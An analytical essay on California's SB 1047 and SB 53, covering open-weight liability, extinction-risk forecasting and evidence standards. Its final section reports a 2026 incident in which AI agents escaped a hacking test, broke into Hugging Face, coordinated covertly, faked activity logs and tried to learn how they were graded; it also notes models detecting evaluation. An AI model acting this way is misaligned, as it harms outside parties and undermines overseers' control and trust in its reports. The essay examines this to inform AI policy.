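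If computing had been 2.5 times cheaper, the stranger would have become a developer by spending the same $12 million, and would have been liable for failing to take reasonable care. No clause expressly released the company, and the attorney general could have argued that the original model materially enabled the attack. The company could have pointed to Wiener's promise, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had fine-tuned substantially.

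If the original model had cost $80 million, nobody would have had a developer's duties, even if someone had spent $12 million altering it. The original would not have been covered, and fine-tuning could create a covered model only from one that was already covered. Victims of the same attack, with the same damage, would have to rely on other law.

### Whether the bill would have deterred open releases

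Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, thought the bill could discourage Meta from publishing large models. Meta had just released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. That was below the bill's threshold, but the next generation might exceed it. Meta trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, but it probably could not stop someone from undoing that training by fine-tuning a downloaded copy. Lee compared the bill's requirements to making a truck manufacturer certify that nobody would turn its trucks into bombs. He also doubted that a court would let Meta defend a release by citing the model's benefits, such as helping defenders find security flaws, and he expected cautious lawyers to advise against publishing.

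Jeremy Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, reached a stronger conclusion for Answer.AI. Howard distinguishes releasing a model's weights and code from deploying the model in a working system, and argues that lawmakers should regulate deployed systems because only deployment can do harm directly. Howard cites Qwen 2, a Chinese model that gave the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers changed those answers with fine-tuning that took about 0.03 percent of the original training time. At the time, Wiener proposed to free the original developer of responsibility only if later fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computation. Howard warned that a law that actually covered large models on these terms would block all large open-source development.

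Lee and Howard both wrote before the August amendments. Lee's truck comparison depends on the phrase "reasonable assurance," which the amendments replaced with "reasonable care." A truck manufacturer can take reasonable care without guaranteeing how every buyer behaves. Howard's point about cheap alterations still holds under the final text. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill treated a fine-tuner as a developer only if they spent more than $10 million, so most misuse of altered models would have remained the original developer's concern.

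Critics repeated the warning through August. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development but wanted changes to keep the bill from harming the open-source community. House Science Committee Democrats posted a letter to Wiener predicting that developers would respond to the bill by no longer releasing open models. Wiener had said at a Y Combinator event in July that the goal was "not to shut down open source." The amendments on shutdown and fine-tuning were partly meant to satisfy these critics.

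Brookings replied that the bill would make open releases harder only where a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions showed a lack of reasonable care. Existing negligence law might already lead to the same result. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill banned open weights, but a weaker one to Lee's point about lawyers, because a company that cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable may keep its weights private even when a jury would have approved their release.

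In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Gabriel Weil (2024) accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development but thought the danger justified it. Weil argued that developers should restrict access to a model unless they can be confident that it is unable to do enormous damage in the wrong hands. Weil wanted California to go further and adopt strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Strict liability may be the legal tool that Narayanan and Kapoor said was missing.

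Weil argues that a model that does more good than harm should remain profitable after its developer has paid for the harm. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer gives most of the benefit away. Suppose a release would bring the public $1 billion in benefits and $100 million in expected harm, while the developer would earn $50 million from it. Society would gain $900 million, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million by releasing the model, and so would keep it private. The bill's reasonable care standard would have reduced this problem, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have had to pay for the harm.

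Lee, Howard and other critics of the bill predicted that SB 1047 would deter open releases. Narayanan and Kapoor made a different argument, that open developers can hardly answer for how others use their models. This argument is strongest against a duty to control what strangers do, and weaker against the duties in the final text, most of which a developer could carry out before releasing a model.

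### SB 53 and open-weight models in late 2026

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped new liability. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, states that it "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems." Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of its requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They do not need outside auditors, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. These rules are close to the transparency and incident reporting that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in their 2025 essay.

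SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has no minimum training cost, so it could apply to the $80 million model that SB 1047 would have missed. But it would not make anyone pay for the attack on the grid. The attack would meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, because the damage would not exceed $1 billion. Singer and Phillips-Robins add that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, fell below the operations threshold in 2025, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

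Newer models have since cast doubt on the finding that open-weight models add little risk in cybersecurity. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had observed since it began testing. AISI warns that releasing the weights of such a model would create a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. It values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders with access to the best closed systems time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation does not fully answer this argument for delay, since they too want defenders to have early warning.

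Nathan Lambert, who defends open weights in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also finds this concern less hypothetical than the earlier alarm over GPT-4. Others have moved closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tight control could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money from fixing vulnerable systems.

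Marginal risk remains the usual standard for judging an open release, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. Even a good comparison at release can miss later harm, because others may fine-tune the model. The framework recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring for any open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones.

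## Whether uncertain catastrophic risks can justify a law

Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent harms on a scale that AI had not yet caused. A common argument for such laws is that governments must act because experts think AI is likely enough to cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor examined this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill. They conclude that the experts' estimates are far too unreliable for governments to restrict AI development because of them.

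### Where the probabilities come from

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class." Choosing the class always takes judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only about 20 percent. Forecasters of extinction from AI have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

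A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the estimates do not address loss of control.

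Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records tried to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
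| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Estimates near the top of the AI experts' range are at least 100 times higher than those near the bottom of the forecasting experts' range. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

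Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. They acknowledge that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out because they find them less persuasive and because advocates use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions.

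### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to respond to the argument that a forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still deserve trust after years of good forecasts. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G.

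If ε is G's minimum, 0.01, then G's reports are wrong only for events less likely than ε, which are a share ε of the total. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. F's expected advantage under this score is of the order of ε on the unlikely events, and so of the order of ε² across all events. Chance makes the scores vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. Over *N* forecasts, the average score has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*), which has to be well below ε² before F's advantage is visible. *N* must therefore be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), F's advantage is only about ε³, and *N* rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

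Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. The huge numbers of forecasts they say are needed depend on F and G forecasting different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores would be identical on 99 percent of them, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. An examiner could also ignore the overall scores and check the events to which G gave 1 percent. Out of a thousand such events, about five would happen instead of ten.

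Their point about reference classes still holds after this correction. A forecaster with an excellent record on a thousand unlikely elections and wars has not shown skill at predicting extinction from AI, just as that record would not make the forecaster's prediction of an alien landing credible.

### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to forecasting it as an academic exercise or to companies using the results. Their reason is the political premise, which they later invoked in discussing SB 1047, that beliefs reasonable people can reject do not justify restricting freedom. In their view, a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, especially if the policy is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than others. Their example is restricting open-weight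 models, which would require companies and users to give up a present benefit because of a speculative future risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments using forecasts of extinction from AI in ordinary cost-benefit calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk could appear to justify halting AI development. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born among the victims, so that almost any probability of extinction outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

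Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this premise motivated many of the bill's scholarly opponents. They rely on their own experience and cite no survey. The claim may well be true of people they know, but the critics' published arguments were mostly about other issues, such as open-source development and whether to regulate models or their uses.

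The premise is also hard to apply as a strict rule, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many accepted laws. Narayanan and Kapoor favor compulsory reporting of adverse events, which restricts companies a little. They say that licensing AI developers limits freedom while public funding for defenses does not, and they admit that it is unclear how to measure the harm of violating the principle. In practice, then, the premise requires stronger reasons for heavier restrictions. Most supporters of SB 1047 could accept that and still argue that its burdens were light enough.

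The 2025 essay also defines a "speculative risk" as one where we do not know whether the true risk is zero, but more observation or research could tell us. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. A 10 percent estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet and more measurement would not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, as a speculative risk. They want policymakers to make reducing such uncertainty a goal in itself.

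One weakness of the asteroid comparison is that YR4's path did not depend on what astronomers did, whereas the danger from an AI system depends partly on how its developer trains and contains it. Research might show that one design is safe but not whether the next one will be. Even a speculative risk can call for precautions if evidence about it might come too late to act on.

### How much of the argument applies to SB 1047

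SB 1047 did not rely on any stated probability of extinction, and someone who thought extinction from AI impossible could have supported it. For two of its four kinds of critical harm, $500 million in damage was enough. Costly cyberattacks have happened before, so forecasters have some past cases to reason from, which they don't have for human extinction. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to consider how likely a harm was, but it would have done so for a particular model, with the developer's test results as evidence.

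The definition of speculative risk also fits only part of the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of biological weapons real but deny that it is specifically an AI risk, and they treat cyberattacks as an existing problem. Their doubts about misalignment apply mainly to the bill's clause about models that act with limited human oversight.

The bill's duties to plan, test, hire auditors and report incidents were also lighter than the measures that most worry Narayanan and Kapoor. Their demand for a public justification applies most strongly to the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which could have kept some open-weight models off the market.

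A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why the policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This determines which side must make its case, but not what a legislature should do when neither side can. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to the reader's standard when they recommended policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

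Rough forecasts can also help when a precaution is cheap. Suppose one group of experts gives a $500 billion catastrophe a 3 percent chance, another gives it 0.38 percent, and a rule would reduce the chance by a tenth. If the rule costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 2 percent, so the two groups would disagree about it. If it costs $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and both groups should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that the lower figure has no better basis than zero. They do find forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects useful, since forecasters can build a track record on those.

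### Demands for evidence

In their joint letter of September 2024, Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues write that people disagreed over SB 1047 about which risks mattered most, when they might materialize and who should be responsible. They demand a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy" but do not define the phrase, which leaves open whether SB 1047 was an example. They also write that there is no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order. SB 1047 used the same figure as the executive order.

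In their letter, Bommasani and colleagues recommend research on a wide range of risks, including extreme ones, and more transparency from developers, perhaps with a registry of capable models. They want an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of harm after release. They also propose a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears.

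Newsom's call for an "empirical trajectory analysis" five days later sounds similar, but he used it as a reason to reject a particular bill. Neither he nor the letter's authors said how much evidence would be enough.

An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that something like the blueprint already existed. Several AI companies had promised to adopt certain safeguards if their models reached certain levels of ability. These commitments require a company to plan and test from the start, but they impose burdensome restrictions only when tests reveal a danger. SB 1047 would have made companies write such plans and follow them, without prescribing their content. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests that the bill was closer to the letter's proposals than the letter's call for a high evidentiary standard would imply.

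In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the broader objection that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from gathering it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and those flights encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

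They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because rules on documentation and reporting produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. They list 15 such measures, and SB 1047 contained versions of about half, including incident reports, whistleblower protections and letting courts compare developers' safety plans. Their argument therefore supports most of the bill, but not its ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was substantive.

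Casper and colleagues call the joint letter's milestones too vague to be workable and complain that five of its authors, not including Narayanan, did not disclose ties to industry. They quote Narayanan and Kapoor's book as part of the movement for evidence-based policy, but warn against treating that movement as uniform. By 2025 the two sides agreed on a good deal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "evidence-seeking policies" of their own, including rules that would help researchers monitor how people use AI and how it fails.

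### The expert reports of 2025

The working group that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047 published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report lists Narayanan among the reviewers of its March draft. He was not an author, and the reviewers included people on both sides of the SB 1047 debate, such as Yoshua Bengio and Ion Stoica, so the report is not good evidence of his own views.

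Bommasani, Singer and colleagues do not endorse or oppose any particular legislation, but they argue that policymakers can have evidence of a harm before it occurs. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. They count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, and they recommend outside evaluation of models, whistleblower protections and reporting of adverse events. They also describe how much had changed since the veto. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and models could often detect when they were being evaluated, which might lead testers to underestimate the danger.

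Narayanan co-wrote the paper that appeared in *Science* the next month. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), lead author Rishi Bommasani says the paper is about how policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that governments are not "paralyzed" by the lack of it. He acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The paper's proposals include more transparency about how companies reduce risks, incentives for outside testing before release, and legal protection for independent researchers. Its emphasis differs noticeably from that of the 2024 letter, and it answers part of Casper and colleagues' criticism. But incentives for outside testing are weaker than the duties in SB 1047.

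### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a real incident became part of the argument about hypothetical harms. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the test consisted of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had turned off an unreleased model's guardrails. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was its own.

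Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the findings of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board where agents were communicating, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. According to early reports, the agents were trying to steal the test answers, while later accounts emphasize an attempt to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

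Wiener told Mission Local that critics had dismissed such warnings as science fiction and that "the critics were wrong." He also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because the bill required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a critical failure of controls or autonomous behavior that no user had requested. OpenAI could have disputed whether a break-in at one company increased the risk of harm on that scale. The bill would not have required OpenAI to assess the model for critical harm, since that duty exempted models used only for training or reasonable evaluation. But it required a safety protocol and a means of shutdown before training began, and auditors would have checked compliance. METR's investigators, by contrast, had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

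None of this proves the bill would have prevented the attack. Newsom's office pointed to SB 53 in response, although a state official had told legislators in August that the incident did not meet that law's reporting threshold. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged a veto, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna called for federal regulation instead.

Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering and rejected talk of models having their own intentions. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, wrote in Fortune (2026) that people had long expected such behavior and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent it. These views conflict less than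 they seem to, because better isolation could have stopped this attack even if nobody knows how to train a model that would never attempt one.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two. They agree that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they expect control to become harder as agents improve, and they want companies and governments to invest in control. They also think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Their 2025 essay was more cautious about liability.

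Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These admissions matter for the dispute over SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers before any release. In 2025 they expected that a system would have to behave reliably in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, but a test at OpenAI gave models the opportunity to do harm.

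The incident shows that agents can escape a developer's control and attack an outside company without any malicious user. It is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction or mass casualties, because the agents were pursuing a goal connected with their test, in a setting designed to elicit hacking, and caused nothing close to catastrophic damage. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and a truly rogue one that has left its developer's servers and is working to evade human control. A handful of such incidents also does not give forecasters the reference class they lacked in 2024, since nobody knows how often small failures of control lead to large ones.

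Kapoor and Narayanan think the incident supports their "continuity hypothesis" because agents' dangerous behavior became widely known while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. In their view, this gives society time to respond. The case fits the hypothesis, but such warnings depend on disclosure. The public learned of this one because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. According to the state official, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.
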